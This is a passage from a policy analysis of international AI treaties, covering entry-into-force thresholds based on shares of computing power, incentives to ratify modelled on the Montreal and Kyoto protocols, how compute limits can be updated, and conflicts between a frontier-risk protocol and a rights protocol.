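Gate checks work less well for AI training than for missiles, because training produces nothing large that has to leave the site. Inspectors at a military data centre would need at least a power reading for the whole site and sensors on a sample of chips. If an army refuses even that, the protocol should instead cap the number of AI chips the site may hold, and inspectors should count deliveries at the gate.

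## Setting the entry-into-force threshold and the reasons to ratify

Drafters decide how many states, and which ones, must ratify the protocol before it enters into force and inspectors can enter data centres. If the threshold is too low, the first states to ratify may accept limits that their rivals escape, but a threshold that is too demanding can let one reluctant government hold up all the others. The two AI protocols need nearly opposite thresholds and different incentives to ratify.

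### Counting states or measuring shares

Most treaties enter into force once a set number of countries have ratified them. The weapons convention needed 20 ratifications and the landmine treaty needed 40. Nobody can dispute a count, but it gives every country equal weight. In a climate treaty, Monaco, which emitted 71,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, would count the same as the United States, which emitted about 70,000 times as much.

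A share threshold instead requires the ratifying states to hold a minimum share of whatever causes the problem, such as emissions or computing power. The treaty then can't enter into force without most of the states that matter, but large states may get a veto. Suppose the ratifying states must hold at least a share *t* of the total. If a state with a share *s* stays out, the others can hold at most 1 − *s*, which is too little if *s* is more than 1 − *t*. At a threshold of 60%, any state with more than 40% can therefore block the treaty alone.

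Each refusal to ratify lowers the share another state needs to block entry into force. If *t* is the combined share required for entry into force and states with a combined share *r* have already refused, another state can block it with a share greater than 1 − *r* − *t*.

### How Russia acquired a veto over Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after 55 parties to the climate convention had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 (Article 25, reproduced in the United Nations list of parties). A state could therefore block the protocol alone only if it had produced more than 45% of those emissions.

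No state had a large enough share of emissions to block the protocol alone. The UNFCCC secretariat's table gives the United States 36.1%, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5% and Germany 7.4%. But in 2001 President George W. Bush withdrew American support. The other industrialised countries held 63.9%, only 8.9 points above the required 55%, so Russia could now block the protocol. Japan nearly could too, since the remaining countries held just 55.3% without Japan and the United States.

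Australia, with 2.1%, also stayed out until it ratified in December 2007. Without those two countries, Japan and Germany each had a large enough share to block the protocol too, but both had ratified by early June 2002.

Iceland became the 55th party to the Kyoto Protocol on 23 May 2002, which met the requirement for the number of parties. By the end of that year, the industrialised countries that had ratified accounted for about 44% of emissions, and the parties were waiting for Russia to ratify. Russia did so on 18 November 2004, raising the total to about 62%. The protocol became binding on its 128 parties ninety days later, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*.

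Russia gained from its position. In late 2001 the other governments nearly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. Drafters who give a state a veto should expect it to demand concessions before it ratifies.

The threshold kept the United States from blocking the Kyoto Protocol's entry into force, but the protocol took effect without the largest emitter of the time.

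### Montreal's two thirds and the test ban's list

The Montreal Protocol required fewer states but a larger share. Its *Article 16*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, required at least 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption of the controlled chemicals. Only a state with more than a third of that consumption could have blocked entry into force alone.

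Negotiators argued about the figure until the last days. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty* reported that the draft allowed a veto only to countries that together had 40% of world production. The United States then proposed a veto for any country with at least 10%, a group that included Japan and the Soviet Union. American officials wanted to protect their industry from competitors in countries outside the treaty. One official expected all the major countries to join, and so considered the veto more symbolic than real. Canada, France and others opposed the proposal, which New Zealand's chief delegate compared to "basing votes at the International Whaling Commission on the size of your catch". The Soviet Union supported it.

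With the lower threshold, the protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its text allowed. The American worry was still reasonable, and it would probably be stronger in talks on frontier AI.

An AI text should leave out another condition in Article 16 of the Montreal Protocol, which kept the protocol from entering into force until the Vienna Convention had enough ratifications to do so too. This did no harm in 1989, but a frontier-risk protocol should be able to enter into force before its parent treaty.

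The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in an annex ratify it. These states had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the final negotiations. Several nuclear powers insisted on a list that included India, Pakistan and Israel. India objected that the others were trying to pressure it into joining, and has never signed. The United States and China signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which left the treaty nine ratifications short.

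A long list of required ratifiers can keep a treaty from entering into force even if most governments are willing. If each of 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 0.95^44, or about 10%. For two states it would be about 90%. Real decisions aren't independent, since governments watch one another, but the difference is large enough that a long list would still be much riskier.

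The test-ban treaty has been useful even though it has not entered into force. Its signatories created a preparatory commission, whose worldwide network of monitoring stations detected all six North Korean nuclear tests from 2006 to 2017. Signatories to a frontier-risk protocol could likewise start the chip register and train inspectors while they wait for the last ratifications.

### Who could block a frontier-risk protocol

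Computing power is much more concentrated than emissions were in 1990. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that, of the AI computing power chipmakers have supplied since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. All other countries have about 18%.

| Share that ratifying states must hold | Can the United States block alone? | Can China block alone? | Can China block if the United States has refused? |
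|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | No | No | No |
| 25% | No | No | Yes |
| 50% | Yes | No | The threshold is already out of reach |
| Two thirds | Yes | No | The threshold is already out of reach |
| 95% | Yes | Yes | The threshold is already out of reach |

The United States can block entry into force at any threshold above 28%, while China can do so only above 90%. The United States alone meets the share requirement at any threshold up to 72%. A two-thirds rule copied from the Montreal Protocol could therefore bring the AI protocol into force with the United States as a party but not China.

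The US Senate would be very unlikely to accept that. In July 1997, months before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, it voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that set no commitments for developing countries, and senators mainly had China in mind. An American president would probably ask for a threshold that requires China's ratification, much as the Reagan administration asked for one that required ratification by Japan and the Soviet Union.

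A threshold above 90% of computing power would give China a veto on paper, but the result depends on how computing power is measured. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. China had 15% of the performance of large clusters in May 2025, counted by the country where they are located, and the United States had about three quarters, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*. China's veto would begin at 95% on the ownership figure and at 85% on the cluster figure. A threshold of 92% would therefore give China a veto on the cluster figure but not on the ownership figure, and the dispute over which to use could last for years.

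Location is the better measure for this protocol because the state where a data centre stands can admit inspectors and cut the power. Ownership matters too, since a government can regulate its own companies' sites abroad, but counting by ownership instead would make little difference to the American total. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

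Drafters also need a base date for measuring shares. Kyoto and Montreal both used a past year, so no government could change its share afterwards, and emissions changed slowly enough that the 1990 figures were still useful in 2005. But according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. If the installed total grew at the same rate, it would be 16 times as large after three years, and the chips that existed on the base date would make up about 6% of it. The shares might still not change much, but nobody could rely on that. Drafters would probably do best to choose the last day of the year before adoption and attach the table of shares to the protocol, as Kyoto's negotiators attached theirs to the conference report.

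The simplest solution is to name the two states. This gives each a permanent veto, but in practice they already have one, since neither is likely to accept limits without the other. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent. It required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, plus 40 other states, and entered into force 20 months after it opened for signature. The three named governments wanted that treaty, whereas several of the 44 states listed in the test-ban treaty's annex did not want the test ban.

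Negotiators can also let willing states start early. The 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America required every state in the region to ratify, but let each government waive the requirement for itself. Those that did so were bound from 1969, decades before Cuba completed the set in 2002. A possible clause for the frontier-risk protocol is:

> This protocol shall enter into force 30 days after ratification by the United States, China, and other states that together host at least half of the remaining computing power listed in the annex. States that have ratified may agree to apply it among themselves before then.

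At present shares, the parties to the full protocol would host at least 91% of computing power when it took effect. A third country could block it alone only if it hosted more than half of the remaining 18%.

### Why the rights protocol can start small

The rights protocol needs a low threshold that simply counts ratifications, because a use ban protects each party's own people whatever other states do. The supervisory body can also begin work with only a few parties, and its first decisions would show hesitant governments how it interprets words like "unrelated". Suppliers would have to write inspection clauses into some of their contracts, and might find it easier to use the same contract everywhere.

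A very small membership causes problems. If the inspectorate cost $6 million a year, ten parties would pay an average of $600,000 each, while sixty would pay $100,000. The first governments to join are likely to have good records, so early inspections may find little. The optional protocol to the torture convention handled growth sensibly. It needed 20 ratifications to enter into force, which took three and a half years, and its inspection body had 10 members until the fiftieth ratification, when the number rose to 25. An AI rights protocol could copy both the ratification threshold and the rule for enlarging the inspection body.

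For a protocol on frontier risks, it would be a mistake to set the entry-into-force threshold as a number of ratifications. Fifty states could ratify without the United States or China, and the protocol would then enter into force but cover at most 18% of the world's computing power.

Some of the fifty countries might have leverage through the chip supply chain, but they could use it through a shared export policy without accepting limits on their own developers before their competitors did.

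### Montreal's trade limits

Whatever the threshold, governments need some reason to ratify. Montreal's drafters made it expensive to stay outside. The original rules, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, worked in stages:

- Within a year of entry into force, parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties.
- Within three years they had to list products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban those imports as well.
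- Within five years they had to decide whether they could also restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics that factories had cleaned with CFCs.

Parties also agreed to discourage exports of the relevant technology to non-parties and to give no new subsidies or aid for them. The 1987 text required only developing-country parties to ban exports of the original chemicals to non-parties. The amended rules, also in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, require every party to do so from 1993.

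Both versions let the parties permit trade with a non-party if their meeting finds that it fully complies with the controls and it has submitted data to prove this. A government can therefore avoid the trade limits by following the controls without joining. This makes the limits easier to defend as protection for the ozone layer than if they applied to every country that had not signed.

The threshold strengthened the trade limits. By the time the protocol entered into force, states with at least two thirds of 1986 consumption had joined, so a producer outside it could expect to sell in at most a third of the old market. The limits also suited the parties' own manufacturers, which did not want competition from unregulated factories, so the parties had good reason to enforce them.

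There is suggestive evidence that the Montreal Protocol's trade limits changed countries' decisions. South Korea, which exported large amounts of electronics and household appliances, joined in February 1992, as the product restrictions approached. Taiwan could not join but applied the controls anyway. Every UN member state had joined by 2009. But the trade limits were not the only reason, because chemical companies were also developing affordable substitutes in those years and the scientific evidence on CFCs had become much stronger.

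A more recent case suggests that ratification doesn't always depend on trade limits already in force. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that warm the climate, to the protocol. Its trade limits don't start until 2033, yet more than 150 states have ratified it. Some may have acted because they knew the limits were coming, and many also wanted the funding that came with ratification.

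### The Multilateral Fund

China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol in its first years because poorer countries would have had to pay for a problem that richer ones had caused. In June 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra costs of complying. They gave it $160 million for three years and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. This is unusually clear evidence that funding can induce countries to join, although the protocol's trade limits also put pressure on both governments.

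The parties decide every three years how much to put into the Multilateral Fund, after their technical panel estimates the need. In 2023 they agreed on just under $1 billion, the largest amount until then (IISD, *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*). For 2027 to 2029, the panel estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026). The parties approved $695 million in Kigali in November 2026 (EcoPortal, *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares*, 2026). That is 41% to 57% of the estimate and roughly 30% less than in 2023.

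The results for HFCs look good so far. Almost all parties have met their initial targets, and world production and consumption peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The Fund has approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 countries, or about $1.9 million each. But the initial target for most developing countries was only a freeze, and the expensive reductions come later. A funding cut at this point is a poor sign, and governments that ratify an AI protocol because of promised money should expect donors to reconsider every few years.

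Kyoto offered some money but had no trade limits. Developing countries had no emission targets and could earn money from projects that cut emissions, so most of them had strong reason to ratify. The United States faced no trade penalty for staying out and avoided the cost of the cuts. Canada ratified in December 2002, missed its target by a wide margin, and announced its withdrawal in December 2011, also without a trade penalty. Trade limits like Montreal's would have been harder to design for carbon because nearly every product takes energy to make. Parties would have hurt themselves by blocking so much trade.

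### Chips, markets and shared computing

Chips are the nearest AI equivalent to the chemicals controlled under the Montreal Protocol, because frontier developers can't work without them and few companies make them. Parties could refuse to sell advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the frontier-risk protocol. Following Montreal's example, parties should exempt a non-party that registers its chips and admits inspectors.

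The threat of withholding chips is strongest while they are scarce. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that chip production now limits how fast companies can add computing power, which gives the United States more leverage. The shortage also gives the United States more reason to put every chip to its most valuable use. A promise of chips is therefore worth more to the country that receives them, but the United States gives up more by keeping it.

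China is more exposed to chip restrictions than its size suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so threatening to do so would add little pressure to ratify. Relaxing those controls for data centres under inspection would be a stronger inducement, but many in Washington would object that it helps a rival.

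Smuggling also weakens the threat. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the lowest figure is enough for ten simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the slower H100 speed, if somebody could gather the chips where they were needed. Export limits slow a determined government, but inspections are still necessary.

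A chip embargo could not easily pressure the United States into ratifying, because the country designs and hosts most AI chips and has close security ties with the other main suppliers. It would want a reliable limit on China, and perhaps an end to the pressure on its own companies to take risks because their competitors will. A fund or a tariff can't substitute for these benefits.

Villalobos and Maas propose conditions on market access, which could be based on standards for due diligence or risk management. They cite evidence that treaties linking duties to economic incentives achieve more, and note that companies outside a large market often follow its rules so they can sell there. Parties could refuse AI services from a developer whose home state has neither joined nor complied.

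For most countries, blocking the leading American models would be much harder than refusing refrigerators made with CFCs. Substitutes for CFCs were on the way, but these countries would have to use weaker models, and their businesses would complain at once. The measure would also affect the United States and China unequally. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so they have less foreign income to lose. Market limits are credible only if most large markets join, which is another argument for a high threshold.

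For states without frontier developers, a reward will probably work better than a threat. Joining would cost them little, because they would need only a chip register, some trained staff and perhaps a national auditor. If this cost about as much as the average HFC plan, a fund could support 100 countries for about $190 million. Most of them would rather have computing power, which is expensive. At 2025 prices, the ozone fund's entire $695 million would buy about 22,000 H100s, not counting buildings and electricity. Split among 100 countries, that is 220 each, and even all 22,000 together would be too few for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP at the slower speed.

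This computing power would still be useful for medical research or for models in languages that large companies neglect. The parties should provide it through remote access to inspected data centres rather than by shipping chips. They could then end access if a state left the protocol, and they would not be spreading the equipment they were trying to track.

### Using one protocol's inducements for the other

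Because chips are the strongest inducement available, supporters of the use bans may ask to reserve them for states that ratify both protocols. The Montreal Protocol suggests a fair test for that request. Its trade limits applied to the chemicals that caused the harm and to products that depended on them, not to unrelated goods such as wheat, and a country could escape the limits by complying.

Chips fail this test for social scoring, which can run on an ordinary database. A country that lost its chip supply over a scoring scheme would also lose computing for its hospitals. Tying chips to social scoring or face recognition would also damage the frontier-risk protocol. If China had to give up mass face recognition to get chips for inspected data centres, it would most likely refuse both protocols, and the limits on dangerous systems would fail because of an unrelated dispute. These conditions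 would recreate the package rule that drafters avoided by letting states choose their protocols.

Large-scale video surveillance sometimes uses advanced chips. Parties to the rights protocol can reasonably refuse chips for a particular surveillance centre, as they would refuse the cameras, but they should not refuse chips to the whole country.

The reverse link, which would tie aid under the rights protocol to accepting limits on AI training, is no better. The rights protocol might have a fund to train data protection authorities and buy testing tools. If donors withheld that money from a state because it rejected the limits, they would hurt the residents the protocol exists to protect and hardly change the state's policy on frontier AI.

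Shared computing is the only inducement that could serve both, because it has so many uses. The parties can forbid anyone to use a shared data centre for mass surveillance or social scoring, and suspend users who do. That condition covers only how the data centre is used, so a state that had ratified just the frontier-risk protocol could still accept it.

Governments can use their own trade policy to reward ratification of the rights protocol more broadly. The European Union already gives lower tariffs to some poorer countries that ratify and carry out 27 conventions on human rights, labour, the environment and good governance. It suspended Sri Lanka's benefits in 2010 over human rights and restored them in 2017. It could add an AI rights protocol to its list without requiring anything from the parties to the frontier-risk protocol.

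## Updating the protocols and resolving conflicts between them

Parts of an AI protocol will go out of date soon after states ratify it, and the parties can update them by amendment or adjustment. After the parties adopt an amendment, each state decides whether to ratify it, and it normally binds only the states that do. An adjustment changes a number or date already in the protocol. It binds every party without new ratification because each state accepted the adjustment procedure when it joined.

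### How the Montreal Protocol adjusts its limits

The procedure in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* has four steps:

1. The parties assess the control measures, at least every four years, with the help of expert panels.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The meeting seeks consensus. If every effort fails, two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
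4. The depositary notifies all parties, and the adjustment takes effect six months later unless the decision sets another date.

Parties can use this procedure to change the size and timing of cuts and the ratings of how harmful each chemical is. They need an amendment to add a chemical.

The original rule instead required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat, so the largest consumers could together block a cut. A 1990 amendment replaced this requirement with the double majority, which gives developing countries a veto as a group.

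The parties to the Montreal Protocol have never needed to vote on an adjustment. In 1990 they turned a 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrialised countries to 1996. In September 1997 they adopted adjustments and an amendment at the same meeting. The adjustments took effect six months after the United Nations notified the parties, but the amendment did not enter into force until November 1999, and then only for the states that had ratified it.

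Some governments will dislike being bound by a vote they lost. American courts may also be wary. In 2006 a US appeals court held that it could not enforce the Montreal parties' decisions on exemptions for a pesticide, partly because treating them as law would raise constitutional doubts. Those decisions were not adjustments, and the Senate had approved the adjustment procedure as part of the protocol. But senators would probably examine a procedure more closely if it could restrict the country's leading technology companies.

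### The Doha and Kigali amendments

The Kyoto Protocol had no procedure for adjusting its emission targets, so setting a second round, for 2013 to 2020, required an amendment. The parties adopted it in Doha on 8 December 2012. According to the UNFCCC, three quarters of them, or 144, had to accept it. Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) reported that Nigeria became the 144th with hours to spare. According to the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020), the amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period the targets covered.

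The delay did less harm than it might have, because the European Union had already put its target into its own law. But for eight years the protocol did not legally bind any government to the new targets.

The Kigali Amendment needed only 20 ratifications and entered into force on 1 January 2019, a little over two years after its adoption. By November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica. The low threshold let it take effect quickly, but China and India did not join until 2021, and the United States until 2022. A tighter limit on AI training would achieve almost nothing if it bound only twenty small countries for the first few years.

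### How fast a compute limit goes out of date

Suppose the parties set a limit of 10^26 FLOP because they worry about what a model trained on that scale could do. Better algorithms and data then reduce the compute needed for the same ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer can build an equally capable model with 10^26 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The parties would have to lower the limit to that level to cover the new model.

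The threefold figure is roughly what researchers found for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the compute those models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. More recent estimates are higher. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

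| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after one year | After three years | After eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^22 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^23 | 10^18 |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^20 | 2.6 × 10^12 |

The last column assumes that a new limit takes as long as the Doha Amendment did. If progress were tenfold a year, the new limit would have to be 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about 42 minutes. A phone could perform the number of operations in the row below in a few seconds. Neither number is realistic, because progress would have to slow long before then. But even if progress were only twofold a year, the old limit would be 256 times too high.

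The estimates are shaky. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found values from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, using a method its authors consider quite unreliable. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better data, including data that stronger models produce, and from a few methods that help most at large scale. If so, a limit might weaken more slowly than the table suggests, because small training runs would benefit less from those methods and a ban on the largest runs would leave developers with fewer new models to learn from.

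A fixed compute limit would still cover the leading developers but miss those who follow them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that AI chips' performance per dollar rises 49% a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the improvement in chips would cut the cost of a $100 million model to about $1.1 million after three years. With a tenfold yearly gain, the cost would fall to about $30,000.

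The Montreal Protocol's timetable is too slow for adjusting the limit. It requires six months' notice before the meeting and another six months after parties are notified of the decision, so a change takes at least a year, and the right limit could fall tenfold in that time. Thirty days for each period would be better. In an emergency, the agency could lower the limit at once, as in MIRI's drafts, and call a special meeting to confirm the change.

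Lowering the limit also stops working once too few chips are needed to reach it. At the slower speed, 29 H100s can reach 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, and no inspectorate could watch every group of 29 chips in the world. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. The protocol should therefore set a floor, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, and require an amendment to go below it. Starting from 10^26, the limit would reach that floor in about four years if cut threefold a year, or two years if cut tenfold, and governments would have to agree on what comes next before then.

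### What the parties could change by vote

| | Adjustment by vote | Amendment, with each state's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-risk protocol | Compute limits above the floor; the size of cluster that parties must register; conversion rates between chip models; tests for dangerous abilities | Limits below the floor; new kinds of limit, such as on research or on running models; wider inspection powers |
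| Rights protocol | Contents of the public register; how long operators keep logs; test methods | New bans; wider exceptions; new powers for inspectors |

The compute annex needs more than one limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that further training of a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to create it, so a limit on total training compute can miss this further training. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also cap processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second. The parties should be able to adjust all these limits together.

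The voting rule for the frontier-risk protocol is harder to choose. Montreal's original rule, applied to computing power, would give the United States a veto but not China. A fairer rule would require the votes of two thirds of the parties, including both countries, which would give each a veto. What happens after a veto then matters most. So that the licensing limit keeps falling during a deadlock, the annex should lower it automatically, threefold every year until it reaches the floor, unless the parties decide otherwise.

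Raising a limit should be harder than lowering it. If the parties lower it too far, they lose some useful models for a year and can reverse the decision. Raising it too far may let somebody train a dangerous model, and Barnett argues that other states could never verify that its owner had deleted every copy. The upper limit, above which training is banned, should therefore rise only by consensus and after the scientific panel has found that safety methods have improved.

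It is unclear what the panel should look for. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set specific criteria for ending its restrictions. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for relaxing the limit. Companies would work hard to meet any published condition, whether or not the danger had passed, so the panel has good reason to keep some of its tests secret.

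Bans on particular uses of AI age differently. A rule against rating people and then treating them worse in an unrelated matter applies as clearly to a spreadsheet as to the newest model, and better algorithms don't weaken it. New techniques can create gaps, but a ban that refers to "bodily features" already covers cameras that recognise people by their walk. A committee can settle most questions about new techniques by interpretation. In 1988 the UN Human Rights Committee applied a 1966 privacy article to computer databanks without any change to the text.

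Interpretation is also more practical than amendment, because even minor amendments to rights treaties can fail. A 1992 amendment to change who pays for the torture convention's committee is still not in force. A ban on superhuman persuasion is the exception among the AI rules that protect people's rights, because it depends on a measured ability and so would need adjustable tests, as the frontier-risk protocol does.

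The rights protocol should not let a majority widen its exceptions by vote, because governments that use AI surveillance could gradually vote the ban away.

### Where the two protocols could collide

To detect someone who splits a forbidden training run across several cloud rentals, the agency must know who the customers are and how many chips each one used for how long. A surveillance ban limited to identifying people by their bodily features in public places would allow these records. If supporters of the rights protocol won broader wording, closer to UNESCO's "mass surveillance", a customer could argue that keeping the records violates the ban.

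The conflict gets worse as the compute limit falls. Only large companies rent enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but some universities and many small firms could rent enough for 10^24. Each cut in the limit adds people whose records the state must collect, which is another reason to set a floor on the limit.

MIRI's revised draft could cause a more serious conflict. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the training data it opens to inspectors could include health and banking records. Inspectors are not allowed to remove the data, but another article requires the technical body to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. A European hospital that trained a medical model on those terms could hardly keep its patients' records private.

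An exception in one protocol can also obstruct inspections under another. Suppose a government runs face recognition for its intelligence service in a data centre with 30,000 chips, and the rights protocol lets it withhold the watchlists from foreign experts. When frontier-risk inspectors ask whether the chips are also training a model, the government cites that exception and refuses to let them in. Even if it isn't training one, it can't prove this to its rivals, and Barnett notes that an honest state must be able to prove its honesty to them.

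### The rule on successive treaties

Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties deals with successive treaties on the same subject matter. If one treaty states that it is subject to another, the other prevails. Otherwise, the later treaty prevails between states that belong to both. If one state belongs to both treaties and another belongs to only one, the treaty they share governs between them.

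Article 30 gives little help if states can choose their protocols. Suppose state A has joined both AI protocols, B only the frontier-risk protocol, and C only the rights protocol. A must give B its records of who rents chips, but it also has a duty to C not to collect them. Under Article 30, the frontier-risk protocol governs A's relations with B and the rights protocol governs its relations with C, but A can't comply with both. Whichever duty it breaks, it remains responsible for the breach.

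The rule has other gaps. It does not resolve conflicts if states adopt both protocols on the same day. Lawyers could argue about whether rights and frontier risks are the same subject matter. The rule also settles claims between states, but customers have the strongest complaint about data collection. The United States has never ratified the convention, although it accepts much of it as customary law.

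Drafters should therefore write their own rule, and it has to pick a winner. The preamble to the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms is a model to avoid. It declares that the protocol does not change states' rights under existing agreements, and then that this is not meant to subordinate the protocol to those agreements. The 1992 North American trade agreement was clearer. It named several environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, whose trade measures would prevail over its own rules. For AI, the frontier-risk protocol could include these clauses:

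> No party shall rely on an exception in another protocol to refuse an inspection under this one. The agency and its inspectors shall not use any practice that the rights protocol prohibits. The agency and the parties shall use records about customers of computing services only to check compliance with this protocol, and shall delete them after two years unless an investigation is under way. If the supervisory bodies of two protocols disagree about their duties, a joint panel shall decide within 60 days. Until then, inspectors may seal the records or equipment in dispute.

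The second clause binds the agency but not the parties' own police. If it bound the police too, a state that had rejected the rights protocol would have to accept part of it to join the frontier-risk protocol, and China might refuse to sign. The third clause does bind the parties, because their police could otherwise easily make use of the customer records. Some governments will object to this clause too, but it covers only data that they would collect because of the protocol.

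In the data centre example, the first clause lets the inspectors in. They can measure what the chips are doing from outside the machines, so the government can keep the contents, including the watchlists, secret.

### Hydrofluorocarbons

Treaties can also work against each other even when every party obeys both. The Montreal Protocol required countries to give up CFCs and later the milder chemicals that had replaced them. Manufacturers switched many products to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and the protocol's Multilateral Fund paid for some of the conversions. Meanwhile, the Kyoto Protocol included HFCs among the gases that industrialised countries were supposed to cut.

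By 2016, HFC consumption was growing by 10% to 15% a year, mainly because HFCs were replacing the chemicals phased out under the ozone treaty, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). HFC emissions were on course to rise from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. The treaty still helped the climate overall, because CFCs are stronger greenhouse gases than HFCs, but it could have helped much more if the parties had planned for the substitutes earlier.

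Kyoto's rules caused a problem for the ozone treaty as well. Factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant that the Montreal Protocol was phasing out. The credits were worth so much more than the cost of destroying the gas that some factories had a reason to make more of the refrigerant.

Article 30 could not have fixed either problem, because nobody was breaking a treaty. The parties had to negotiate for seven years before adopting the Kigali Amendment. For part of that time, China and India argued that HFCs belonged under the climate convention. Some developing countries' limits don't start until 2028.

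The amendment also has a useful conflict clause. The climate convention's main duties cover greenhouse gases "not controlled by the Montreal Protocol", so bringing HFCs under that protocol might have removed them from the climate treaties. The negotiators added an article to prevent this.

An AI framework could produce similar side effects. Governments might buy systems for tracking chip customers and then use them to follow dissidents. Strict privacy rules might lead operators to delete the logs that investigators need after an accident. A ban on renting commercial computing power for surveillance might push intelligence services to build their own data centres, where inspectors of frontier AI have the least access.

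The parent treaty should require the scientific panel to report every two years on how each protocol affects the aims of the other. Since the parties can't foresee every effect, the treaty should also require the conference to respond to each report within six months, even if only to explain why it won't act.

### Bargaining and budgets

A government can also obstruct one protocol to get its way on the other. Suppose the rights committee opens an inquiry into a country's street cameras. If both protocols share a budget that requires consensus, that country can block funding for frontier inspectors until the committee drops the inquiry.

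Bargaining of this kind is sometimes useful, because trading concessions can help states reach agreement. The safest compromise is to allow such trades in negotiations over new protocols and amendments, but not in the running of protocols already in force. Each protocol should have its own budget, which only its parties vote on. If they can't agree, the previous year's budget should continue automatically, with an increase for inflation.

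Separate budgets would also make it harder for one protocol to leave the other short of staff. Both need engineers who can test AI systems, and the frontier-risk protocol would probably win most contests for them because its rich members fear a catastrophe. Borrowing specialists for a few weeks at a time could help the rights inspectorate, but it needs some of its own.

Even a successful treaty can run short of money for basic work. According to the Ozone Secretariat, only $360 million of the Multilateral Fund's latest $695 million was new, and the rest was left over from earlier years. At the same meeting, the ozone parties agreed to try a shorter working-group meeting in 2027 and to let two technical committees report only every two years, but they could not agree on arrangements for new atmospheric monitoring stations. EcoPortal reports that a dispute about the name and membership of a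 regional group overshadowed the end of the meeting.

These savings are small, and none of them is evidence that HFCs have displaced the older ozone work. But an adjustment depends on expert assessments, so spending less on experts could eventually delay the limits. Such a delay would affect an AI treaty within months.

### Early signs of trouble

An evaluator could publish the following measurements every year. The warning levels are rough suggestions, and the parties should revise them once they have a few years of data.

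| What to measure | Warning level |
|---|---|
| Least compute used to train any model that fails the protocol's danger tests | Below the licensing limit |
| Time from the panel's proposal of a new limit to the day it binds the parties | More than four months |
| Share of computing power in states that have not ratified the latest amendment | More than 10% |
| Inspections that a state refuses or delays by citing the other protocol | Two in a year |
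| Requests for customer records that come from police and not from inspectors | Any |
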